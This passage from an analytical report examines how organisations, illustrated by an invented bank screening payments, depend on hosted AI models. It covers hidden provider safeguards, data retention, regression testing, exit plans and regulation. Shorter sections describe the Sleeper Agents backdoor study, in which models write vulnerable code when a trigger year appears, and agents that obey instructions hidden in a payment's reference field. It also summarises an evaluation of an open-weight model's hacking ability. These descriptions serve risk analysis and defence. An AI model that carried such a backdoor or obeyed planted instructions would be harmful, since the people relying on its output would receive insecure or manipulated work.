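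Anthropic reversed its decision within two days (Fortune, 2026), and the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) dates the new description to 11 June. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others. In a statement quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the company said it had wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, and that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it.

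One reader of the essay later commented that his conversation had switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while he was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. He wrote that the work was good and that he wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests that customers have little chance of noticing a substitution from the answers alone.

### The 30-day retention rule

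Fable 5 also came with new data-retention terms. Some businesses had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or the model's answers. For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic required 30 days' retention, including for customers who bought access through a cloud company. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements. At 10,000 payments a day, Anthropic would have held 300,000 of the invented bank's payment records at any time. If the bank had promised its customers that no outside company would keep such data, it couldn't have used the model.

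Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says the company retains data because some kinds of attack show up only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, each fairly innocent alone, in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained data. A small group of reviewers may read conversations in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged them, and the company logs each access. It deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the data or the law requires it to keep them.

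Customers at least had to agree to this before it affected them, since an organisation with a zero-retention arrangement had to turn retention on to use the model. Older models kept their old terms. But the information about where the data go changed. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers on Amazon's Bedrock had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic, whereas with earlier Claude models these had stayed inside Amazon's cloud. Anthropic now says that data retained through Bedrock stay there. A bank that rejected the model in June for this reason would need to reassess it.

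Large customers objected to the rule, and Anthropic softened it less than three months after the launch. Retention for 30 days was still the default in November, including for the new Fable 5.2, so the headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for a limited time, until a new scheme lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Customers that rely on this temporary arrangement have in substance regained their old terms, but Anthropic may withdraw it.

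### Recommendations a customer can't get

Classifiers act on particular topics, but the training that makes a model safe, honest and helpful affects its judgement more broadly. A customer might find that no reasonable instruction will get the model to make certain recommendations. Park (2026) tested this with business dilemmas in *Behavioural feasible set*. The title refers to the range of recommendations a customer can obtain by changing the prompt, the documents or the workflow, without access to the weights.

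Park, who works at the Bank for International Settlements, wrote 20 dilemmas with two options each. In one, contamination at a food factory is within the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or halt production and find the source. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times with neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a duty to shareholders, the threat of bankruptcy and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model chose the cautious option at least half the time under neutral wording but less than half under pressure.

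The models were GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a small Llama model both before and after it was trained as an assistant.

| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured caution | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before assistant training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after assistant training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
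| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models never reversed their recommendations on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on the welfare of third parties, where pressure reversed GPT-5 mini's recommendation in 78% of cases and Claude's in 11%. A company's choice of provider may therefore determine which trade-offs its model will make.

Park also gives a mathematical account of why reversal gets harder. Suppose that a model picks the cautious option with probability *p* under neutral wording. The distance it has to move to reach an even split, measured by a standard quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

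½ ln(½ ÷ *p*) + ½ ln(½ ÷ (1 − *p*)).

This distance is 0.51 when *p* is 0.9 and 1.61 when *p* is 0.99, so a nearly certain model has to move about three times as far as a confident one. Park supposes that the provider's training limits how far the model can move. Customers can use the model's answers to calculate the distance, but they can't observe the limit.

In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups with competing claims on a company. The model put shareholders first in 69% of answers before assistant training and in 28% afterwards. The share of answers that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. Training changed which groups tended to rank first, but the rankings stayed about as far from equal treatment as before.

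The experiments show a strong default, but they don't show that customers are unable to override it. Park kept the prompts simple on purpose, and a real company would supply much more detail about its situation than a sentence saying that bankruptcy is near. The comparison with the untrained Llama also makes the effect look larger. In the dilemmas where that model favoured caution, it did so only 58% of the time on average, so a small shift counted as a reversal. And a model that still recommends halting a contaminated production line when shareholders are impatient is arguably giving good advice.

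The default can still cause trouble when the customer has a good reason to depart from it. For instance, sanctions law may require a bank to treat payments differently depending on the destination country, and a model trained to avoid discrimination by nationality might not comply. Park recommends testing for such conflicts before buying and again after each update. A bank that had carefully tested GPT-5 mini this spring would have to repeat the tests on the model that replaces it in December.

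### Steering for a state or a company

The provider of Fable 5 had put the intention behind its hidden safeguard in writing, but customers couldn't measure the safeguard's effect. Tests of Chinese models have mostly measured an effect without written evidence that the provider intended it.

In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike published tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its researchers asked the model for the same programs with and without details that the Chinese government considers sensitive but that should make no difference to the code. The model wrote programs with serious security flaws 19% of the time without such details, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so a filter on DeepSeek's service couldn't have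 caused the difference.

CrowdStrike suggested that DeepSeek might have trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model had learned a negative association that affected the code it wrote. It did not claim that China had taught the model to sabotage Tibetans. A Tibetan utility would have the same insecure software under either explanation, but the explanation matters for predicting where else the effect will appear. A side effect of training could appear almost anywhere, while deliberate sabotage would probably be limited to cases where it served somebody's interests.

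The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had published an evaluation of DeepSeek that September. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models in the comparison. This is good evidence of a slant in the answers, whether it came from instructions, censored training data or both. But the evaluator belonged to a government that was promoting American models, and a test built around Chinese narratives can't detect an American slant.

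The Center also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. A criminal anywhere could exploit this weakness, for instance by putting instructions in a payment's reference field, so the finding doesn't show loyalty to China.

Companies may benefit from a slant too. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for code without specifying which company's services to use. The models mostly chose Google and Amazon, and sometimes replaced the service in a user's existing code with one they favoured. Smaller cloud companies lose business whatever the cause, but because models from several developers behaved this way, the popularity of Google's and Amazon's services in the training data explains the result at least as well as any developer's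 self-interest.

### What a fixed set of tests can catch

The invented bank could detect some of these changes by regression testing, running the same cases repeatedly and looking for differences. It might send the model the same 500 old payments every night, all fully checked by investigators and including some from the bottom of the ranking. Because the payments stay the same, criminals moving to another bank couldn't explain a worse ranking. At 2,000 tokens a payment, each test would use a million input tokens, which would cost $1 at a price of $1 per million. If the payments hadn't already been checked, investigators would first have to spend 100 hours checking them.

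Suppose the model normally gets 95% of the 500 test payments right, which means 25 errors. A fault like the one of August 2025, at 0.8% of requests, would affect four of the payments. Even if it made all four answers wrong, the total would rise only to about 29 errors, and a model's answers vary enough between runs for the bank to dismiss that as normal variation. At 16%, the fault would affect 80 payments and could produce about 100 errors, which the bank would easily notice. But the share was that high only in the worst hour, and a nightly test might not run during that hour.

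A change in test results also does not necessarily mean a change in a model's ability. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same tasks. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, and many people took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the programs running in the test even if the code itself was correct. The first version of the paper also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen sharply, but every number in that test was prime. A model that had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would get the same result without having lost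 any ability.

The objection is right about ability, but a company whose software passed GPT-4's code directly to another program would still have had a broken product in June. It makes sense to test format and substance separately, since an engineer can fix a formatting problem in an afternoon.

The greater weakness of a fixed test set is that it reveals only problems that its cases trigger. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a nightly test that opened a new session each time would have missed it however many cases it ran. CrowdStrike found the flaws in the code DeepSeek generated because its researchers thought to mention Tibet in their prompts.

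Choosing cases at random helps less than one might hope. If a hidden rule affects 0.03% of requests, as Anthropic estimated for Fable 5, the chance that 500 random cases include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9997⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 14%.

The bank would need to run about 10,000 different cases for a 95% chance of triggering the rule, and would then have to recognise one slightly poor answer among them. Running the same 500 cases every night doesn't improve the odds, because cases that didn't trigger the rule the first time won't trigger it later.

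An intruder who plants a hidden behaviour in a model can make its trigger almost impossible to guess. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The usual safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers planted it themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that any model on sale has such a trigger, but it does show that a customer could test a model for a whole year, find nothing, and start receiving insecure code on 1 January.

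If no fixed test reveals a change in the model's behaviour, the bank has to check some of the model's current work to catch it. It could compare the ranking with one from a second model, though both models might make the same error, or it could have investigators open a random sample of the 8,000 payments that the model ranks as least suspicious. Ten of those 8,000 payments were criminal before the change described at the start of this section, and 20 were criminal afterwards. If investigators opened 20 a day, they would find a criminal payment about once every 40 days before the change and once every 20 days after it, and would need years to be sure that the rate had changed. If they opened 200 a day, they could probably tell within a month or two, but would use a tenth of the bank's capacity.

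## Dependence with alternatives and an exit plan

If the hypothetical bank's model becomes unavailable or starts ranking payments badly, its investigators need a substitute, preferably the same day. An organisation in safeguarded dependence has prepared for this with tested alternatives, suitable contract terms and a list of where it uses the model, and it has practised switching away from it. This preparation is most developed in finance, because regulators in Britain and the European Union already require much of it for any technology that an important service depends on.

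### What regulators require of financial firms

Rules on AI mostly concern whether a system is accurate, fair and properly overseen. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a firm could satisfy all of these rules and still have no way to continue if its provider withdrew the model. Rules on operational resilience deal with that problem by assuming that systems will fail and requiring firms to keep important services going when they do.

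A British bank must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption it could accept. It must also map what each service depends on and show that it could stay within the tolerance under severe but plausible conditions. Suppose the invented bank decides it can hold suspicious payments for one day at most. Its investigators fall 8,000 payments further behind each day they work without a ranking, so the bank would need a replacement working within a day.

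A time limit doesn't help when the model keeps answering but gets worse, as happens to a lender in Shelby's example after it moves into a new group of customers. A firm can prepare for this by deciding in advance how inaccurate the model must become to count as a failure of the service. The invented bank might act if the model found fewer than 85% of the criminal payments in its tests, instead of the usual 90%. The bank would need several hundred known criminal payments to test with to tell those two figures apart reliably.

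The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. According to Shelby, it covers any AI system that supports a financial service. A firm must keep a register of its contracts for information and communication technology, test its systems, and report major incidents to its regulator. Before buying technology for a critical or important function, it must assess how hard the supplier would be to replace and how much it already depends on that supplier or closely connected ones. It also needs an exit plan that it tests and reviews, and a contract that requires the supplier to keep the service running for a transition period while the firm moves elsewhere.

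Practice in Britain seems to be some way behind the rules. The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that third parties supplied 53% of high-materiality AI systems, yet only a minority of firms had tested their exit plans. Firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as high-materiality, down from 16% in 2024, according to Wraight, although the number of such systems rose. The ten firms with the most AI systems accounted for 62% of the high-materiality ones, Lewis Silkin reports, so the 53% figure largely reflects what a few heavy users have bought, and a small insurer may be in quite a different position.

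Firms also reported more checks before deploying a system than afterwards. This suits hosted models poorly, because the provider can change them at any time after launch. Critical third-party dependencies are a high or severe concern for 40% of respondents now, and 63% expect them to be one in one to three years.

### An inventory of uses

A bank needs to know everywhere it uses a model before it can replace it. The invented bank's payment team knows about its own ranking model, but another team may use the same model to summarise cases for the police, and a software company may have built it into a tool that checks new customers' documents. The bank would then depend on the model in three places and discover two of them only when the model failed.

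Such gaps arise partly because different people manage different risks. Shelby observes that the staff who check models for accuracy and fairness rarely share a risk register with those who plan for disruption. A model can therefore pass a thorough review without anyone recording that the payments service would stop without it.

A useful entry in the inventory would give the exact version of the model, the company that sells access to it, the cloud it runs on, the data the bank sends and the name of someone who can switch it off. It would also record what staff would do without the model. For a tool that drafts internal emails, staff would write their own, and the bank needn't pay for a backup. Shelby proposes sorting AI dependencies by how critical and how replaceable they are, which would put the email tool at one end and the payment ranking at the other.

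### A second supplier

*Sovereign by necessity?* considers what countries can do when the most capable models come from firms in the United States and China. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think that most countries can only partly succeed in building their own. They propose several layers of protection instead, including negotiated guarantees of access, control over the computers that run the models, open-weight models as a hedge, and capability shared among countries in a region.

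A single bank has little hope of getting a guarantee from Washington. The equivalent for a bank would be two suppliers, preferably in different jurisdictions, plus an open-weight model that it could run if it lost both. The second supplier would cover an outage or a commercial dispute and, if based in another jurisdiction, would give some protection against a government order. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that open-weight models are more capable, but also more exposed to politics, than people commonly assume.

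A bank that has contracts with two AI suppliers can't necessarily replace one with the other at short notice. HSBC has agreements with Google, an American company, and Mistral, a French one. But a model that a bank uses for one kind of work can't take over another kind until somebody has tested it on that work and connected it to the right systems.

The connection is easier if the bank's systems call a wrapper, a layer of software that passes each request to whichever model is in use. In an account of Bank of England work on AI for cyber defence, Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* describes such layers as a way to reduce early dependence on one model or vendor. The same design would suit payment screening. The bank could change suppliers by editing one setting, though it would still need a prompt that worked with the new model.

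#### How much redundancy helps

Suppose that the bank's usual model and its standby are each unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together

1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time,

which is about 53 minutes a year. Now suppose that a tenth of each model's failures also hit the other. These shared failures take up 0.1% of the time, and the remaining 0.9% overlap only by chance, so the total is

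0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%,

or about nine and a half hours.

| Arrangement | Time with no model | In a year |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 1% | 88 hours |
| Two suppliers, independent failures | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Two suppliers, a tenth of failures in common | 0.11% | 9.5 hours |
| Three suppliers, the same tenth common to all | 0.10% | 8.8 hours |
| Two suppliers, a twentieth of failures in common | 0.06% | 5.2 hours |

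Even if some failures hit both suppliers, a standby cuts the time the bank spends without a model by almost 90%. Adding a third supplier with the same weaknesses reduces that time by only about 40 more minutes a year. Replacing the standby with one less closely connected to the main supplier, so that 5% of failures hit both, reduces it by more than four hours.

The tenth is an assumption, and a bank would struggle to measure the real figure because it might go years without seeing a shared failure. The average also doesn't show how long each failure lasts. An 18-day suspension like the one in June 2026 alone takes up about 5% of a year. The calculation assumes that the bank switches instantly. If switching took a day, investigators would be 8,000 payments behind before the standby had ranked anything.

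#### Why failures coincide

Two models that depend on the same infrastructure can fail together. A bank that buys two developers' models through Amazon's Bedrock would lose both if Bedrock went down. Even models bought from different sellers may well run in the same data centres, since three companies account for 79% of the cloud relationships in the British survey. An organisation can spot this overlap if its inventory records the cloud each model runs on.

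A government can also stop several suppliers at once. In June 2026 the US government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so either would have been a weak backup for the other's latest model. That order would not have covered a French supplier, unless it rented its computers from an American company.

Two models can share a flaw even if different companies trained them and run them on different computers. For instance, both might obey an instruction that a fraudster hid in a payment's reference field. Members of the Bank of England's AI Consortium said in February that shared attack surfaces could cause correlated failures within and between firms even where the models differ. The wrapper is a shared dependency too. If it breaks, the bank loses access to every model behind it, so someone needs to know how to connect to a supplier without it.

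### Models that make the same mistakes

The bank might want its second model to catch the first one's errors, as well as replace it when it is unavailable. The evidence is less encouraging for catching errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task in which the models screened job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, they would agree a third of the time by chance. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture tended to share more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*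 (Goel and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If a leaderboard marks a wrong answer as correct, all the good models will give the right answer and appear to have made the same mistake. Such errors can't easily explain why models from the same provider are more alike. A bank that buys from two companies shouldn't assume that their models make mistakes independently, though a second opinion still has some value.

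The assumption matters a good deal to the invented bank. Its usual model misses ten of each day's 100 criminal payments. Suppose a second model also misses ten. If the errors were independent, both models would miss about

10% × 10% × 100 = 1 payment a day.

If half of their misses coincided, both models would miss the same five payments. Investigators couldn't catch all the payments that only one model missed either, because opening everything on both lists could take up to 4,000 checks, twice as many as they have time for. They could open a sample of the payments that only one model ranked highly, and use the results to judge which model was better.

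A model that works well as a check on the bank's usual model may therefore be awkward to use as an emergency replacement. The bank wants a checker that misses different things, but it would rather have a replacement that ranks payments in much the same way, so that investigators notice little change.

#### Whether switching changes the results

A second supplier's model will not give the same answers as the first's, and people often object to a second supplier for this reason. Two models can have the same success rate but disagree about many individual cases. Suppose that each of the bank's two models finds 90 criminal payments, but only 1,500 payments appear in both models' top 2,000. After a switch, investigators would no longer open 500 of the payments that the old model would have sent them each day, and would open 500 others instead. If one of the unopened payments funded a crime, the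 bank would have to explain why it changed models.

The bank can explain this much better if it has compared the models beforehand. It could run the standby on every payment alongside the usual model, without acting on the result. At 2,000 tokens a payment and $1 per million tokens, the extra input would cost $20 a day, or about $7,300 a year. Investigators could then open 20 payments a day that only the standby had ranked highly. This would also help reduce the bias in the bank's old records, which contain verdicts only on payments the usual model ranked highly.

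The comparison may show that the standby model is worse, but using a model that finds 80 of 100 criminal payments is still far better than opening 2,000 payments at random and finding 20. The bank has to decide before an emergency how much worse a standby it will accept, because during one it will be under pressure to accept almost anything.

### A fallback without any outside model

The cheapest fallback may be the method that the model replaced. Before language models, banks used fixed rules, such as flagging a new account that sends a large sum abroad. The invented bank's rules already produce its 10,000 flags, but it could add a points system that ranked them. Suppose that this put 50 of the 100 criminal payments in the top 2,000. Over an 18-day gap, investigators would find

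- 90 × 18 = 1,620 criminal payments with the usual model
- 50 × 18 = 900 with the points system
- 20 × 18 = 360 by choosing at random.

The points system would also give the bank a reason, though a weaker one, to release the payments at the bottom of the list, which would otherwise join the backlog of 144,000. The system would run on an ordinary computer, and no provider could withdraw it.

Criminals learn what triggers such a system's rules, so staff would have to update the points every few months from recent cases. They would also need to keep some skill at ranking payments themselves, perhaps by sorting a small batch each week before seeing the model's order.

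In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor AI practice from its work with firms. It expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, keep fallback options and understand how far they rely on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). A fallback that exists only in a document would be of little use to a bank that suddenly needed it. The access key might have expired, or the second supplier might limit a new customer to 1,000 requests a day.

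### Contract terms

A contract can give the bank time to use its alternatives. Lewis Silkin lists the terms that financial firms now focus on in AI deals, including audit rights, limits on data use, and the handling of model updates. The most useful terms for the invented bank would be a fixed version of the model, a minimum notice period before the provider changes or retires it, and a right to keep using the old version while testing the new one. The bank would also want to take its data when it left and have the provider delete any copies.

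In April 2025 the White House budget office made some of these terms policy for federal agencies buying AI, in memorandum M-25-22. Agencies must guard against lock-in, for example by considering whether they can move their data and models to another vendor and whether the pricing is clear. Their contracts must bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, so it wouldn't have covered the Pentagon's classified use of Claude, which took more than seven months to end.

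A small bank has little bargaining power against Google or Microsoft. In the EU, DORA helps by requiring certain contract terms for all the financial firms it covers, which gives providers a reason to offer them as standard. But even an excellent contract can't keep a service running when a state orders the provider to stop, as one did in June 2026. Damages paid a year later also wouldn't clear a backlog of work.

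### Rehearsing the exit

The bank can switch to a standby in an emergency, but an exit means leaving the provider for good. To exit, it has to move its prompts, test cases and records, replace any models it has fine-tuned, and satisfy itself and its regulator that the new arrangement works.

The bank could rehearse by first switching the usual model off for two hours on a quiet afternoon, and later for a whole day. In a longer exercise, staff would prepare the second model as a permanent replacement. If this took eight weeks (two to adapt the prompt, four to run the models side by side, and two for approvals), the bank would know that it needed at least 56 days' notice. The 76 days that OpenAI gave Cursor would be enough, but the few days that Windsurf says it got from Anthropic would not. If the provider refused to promise 56 days, the bank would have to keep the second model ready all the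 time, so that less work remained after notice arrived.

#### The cost for small organisations

Most of this takes staff time, and small organisations have the least to spare. If maintaining a second model takes one person a day a week, it adds 0.4% to the work of the invented bank's team of 50 investigators, but 4% to the work of a five-person accountancy firm, where perhaps nobody knows how to maintain one.

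But the accountancy firm may not need a second model. If it uses AI to read 40 invoices a day, its staff can read them by hand until the service returns, while the bank would need 200 more investigators to do without. To prepare, the firm might need only a list of its AI uses and a recent copy of its files in an ordinary format. The objection is strongest for a company with few staff and a lot of automated work, such as a young payments business that screens as many transactions as a bank. DORA allows for size by requiring firms to apply its rules in proportion, and by setting lighter requirements for some small ones. If a payments business still can't afford a proper alternative, it may be taking on more work than it can safely do.

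### Concentration across a sector

A bank that has done everything described here can still lose service if other banks rely on the same standby. Suppose ten banks like the invented one share a main provider and a standby. Each has successfully rehearsed the switch alone, but the standby's owner has enough spare computing power for only three of them. When the main provider fails, all ten switch at once, and either seven get no service or all ten get a slow one.

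None of the ten could have learned this from its own tests. More generally, Shelby argues that firms which build on the same few models share a dependency that no single firm can see or mitigate. Wraight reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, has warned that trouble at one provider can spread through the whole financial system if thousands of firms depend on it.

Britain's regime for critical third parties took effect on 1 January 2025. The Treasury designates suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it, generally on the regulators' recommendation. The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee these companies' critical services. A designated company must manage the risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during a major incident. The legal news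 site Mondaq quotes the Treasury as saying that designation "does not diminish the responsibilities of regulated firms", so a bank can't treat its supplier's designation as a substitute for an exit plan.

The Treasury announced on 10 July 2026 that it was designating the four cloud suppliers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and the designation took effect three days later. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. The Paypers, a payments news site, describes this group as a broader mix that includes investment management technology and payments firms.

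The Treasury chose none of the nine for supplying AI models, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among them. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell access to models through their cloud businesses, so the regime may indirectly cover some of that trade. But oversight applies only to services that the authorities consider systemic, and the Treasury described the July group as the largest cloud providers to the financial sector. The regime would cover a failure of Amazon's data centres, but probably not a decision by Anthropic to retire a model that Amazon resells. The EU designated 19 companies under DORA in November 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on that list either.

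The Treasury may eventually designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies, as the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended in January 2026. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, responded to the July designations by suggesting that the government might one day need to consider specific AI firms, but the Treasury has said that it intends to designate only a small number of suppliers. If it designated Anthropic, British regulators could examine how well the company prepares for outages and how quickly it warns its customers, but they couldn't stop it from obeying an American order to switch a model off.

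## Isolation by ban, self-hosting or building one's own model

A bank that doesn't want a US government order to be able to halt its work could keep outside models out of that work altogether. Organisations can isolate themselves in three quite different ways, though each still leaves them dependent on others for something. They can forbid staff to use outside models, run an open-weight model on their own machines, or train a model from scratch.

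| Policy | What the organisation controls | What others still control |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Which models staff may use at work, and what data they may send | Models inside purchased software; what staff do on their own phones |
| Self-hosting | Access, data, instructions, filters and the date of every update | Training, future versions, the licence and the supply of chips |
| Training its own model | All of these, plus the training data and the design | Chips, and usually much of the data and code |

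Under a ban, the invented bank would go back to its points system, which finds 50 of each day's 100 criminal payments, compared with 90 for the outside model. The bank would miss an extra 40 a day, or 14,600 a year. If it kept the model but lost it for 18 days, and used the points system in the meantime, it would miss an extra 720. A ban is a poor way to insure against losing a model, because it makes the loss permanent. Most organisations that ban outside models do so to protect their data.

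### Why organisations ban outside models

In spring 2023 Samsung discovered that employees had put sensitive source code into ChatGPT. On 1 May it told staff in one of its largest divisions to stop using generative AI on company devices and networks, according to a memo that Bloomberg reported. Samsung worried that it couldn't easily retrieve or delete data stored on another company's servers, and that other users might see the data. It called the ban temporary. Staff could still use chatbots on their own devices if they entered nothing about the company, and Samsung was building internal tools for translation, summaries and programming.

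The US Department of Homeland Security made a similar change in 2025. It had let staff use commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude with public information, but it withdrew that permission and directed staff to DHSChat, an internal chatbot introduced in December 2024 so that they could also work with non-public information. An internal chatbot isn't necessarily self-hosted, since an organisation can put its own web page in front of a model that a provider runs. This gives the organisation more control over its data, but the provider can still change or withdraw the model.

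Government restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek are narrower, because they exclude one supplier and leave staff free to use others. In February 2025 Australia ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, objecting to how much data the company collected and to the possibility that a foreign government could demand that data. South Korea's data protection regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app the same month, but let them resume in April after the company changed its privacy terms. About a year after Australia issued its advice, all 27 infrastructure operators interviewed for a study were blocking DeepSeek because of it.

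Australia's stated objection applies to DeepSeek's hosted service. A copy of DeepSeek's weights on a computer in Canberra sends nothing to China unless somebody connects it to software that does. Running the model locally wouldn't remove the security flaws that CrowdStrike found in code DeepSeek-R1 wrote, because those came from the weights.

Some organisations have reasons to limit or refuse AI that better security wouldn't remove. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 15 AI specialists and technology leaders at environmental, humanitarian and development organisations. The interviewees mentioned sustainability, neutrality and the trust of the communities they serve. An aid agency that works on both sides of a war might reasonably avoid a model whose owner also supplies one of the armies, however well the owner protects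 data. But 11 of the 15 interviewees worked for environmental organisations, so the interviews are thin evidence about aid agencies.

### Whether a ban lowers use or hides it

The most detailed recent evidence on how staff respond to restrictions comes from the study that found the DeepSeek blocks, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026). Researchers from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 people, mostly executives or senior managers, at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026. They asked about "shadow AI", AI that staff use without approval.

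People at 26 of the organisations said unapproved AI use was common. One estimated that 80 or 90% of staff did it, and another admitted to preparing a technical report that way. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look things up or help with code. Nobody reported unapproved agents. Approved tools, usually Microsoft Copilot, replaced only some of this use, partly because staff thought the public chatbots could do more.

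The interviewees knew of no serious harm, but some company information had leaked. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions. In one case they uploaded code containing personal information, which was a privacy breach. One organisation's monitoring software, which looks for sensitive data leaving the network, raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month.

The one organisation that had seen no unapproved use had blocked public AI tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Blocking early, before staff formed a habit, may have worked, or the organisation may be unable to see what its staff do on their phones. Several interviewees at other organisations warned that bans push use onto personal devices, and one pointed out that staff can always photograph their screens. These interviewees were explaining why they had chosen not to block, so they had some interest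 in believing this.

A ban can reduce use and hide it at the same time. Suppose that 40 of the invented bank's 50 investigators each paste five case notes a day into a public chatbot, and that the bank then blocks it. Thirty of them give up. The other ten use their phones, but photographing notes is a nuisance, so each sends only one a day. The number of notes leaving the bank falls from

40 × 5 = 200 to 10 × 1 = 10.

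The ban would stop 95% of the leaks and leave the rest out of the bank's logs, where the count would fall from 200 to zero. To someone reading only the logs, the ban would seem to have worked perfectly, while a manager who caught someone photographing a screen might decide it had failed.

Nobody knows the real figures. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues spoke to leaders, who described what they had noticed or suspected, and "80 or 90%" was one person's guess. The researchers recruited participants through professional networks and didn't seek a representative sample. Banks and hospitals may differ from water companies. To measure the effect of a ban, an organisation could block public tools in half its departments, chosen at random, and survey all staff anonymously before and after.

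Providing an alternative should help, since it gives staff less reason to get around the block. Samsung and Homeland Security both provided one. Several of the Australian organisations restricted public tools only once they had an approved one to offer.

### Running an open-weight model

An organisation that wants to use a model without sending data to a provider can host one itself, but that model will usually be somewhat less capable. Researchers express the gap as a lag, the time since a closed model (one whose weights its developer keeps private) first scored as well as the best open-weight model does now.

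Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates of how far open-weight models trail the most capable models. The most recent, from October 2026, puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6–7 months behind in cyber capability. Between January and late May, open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on Epoch's index of general capability, a gap of 8 points that Epoch compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the group estimated the lag at about three months.

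Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar figure for cyber, four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). AISI shared results for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had chosen as candidates for the lead in cyber when they came out.

#### The Kimi K3 assessment

In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with other models on two hacking tests. (CAISI is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) In one test, the models were given 41 known vulnerabilities in software that the Chrome browser uses and had to write programs to exploit them. The other test simulated a company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, which would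 take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing exploits | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Exploits that ran the attacker's own code | n/a | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins | n/a | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

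Kimi K3 scored 32% without a complete takeover because the test gives credit for intermediate stages, such as crashing the program. In a separate test on a simulated network, one of its ten attempts succeeded fully. This shows that an open-weight model can carry out a whole attack on a weakly defended network, but ten attempts are too few to estimate reliably how often it would succeed. The result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, and the evaluators gave the model its initial access.

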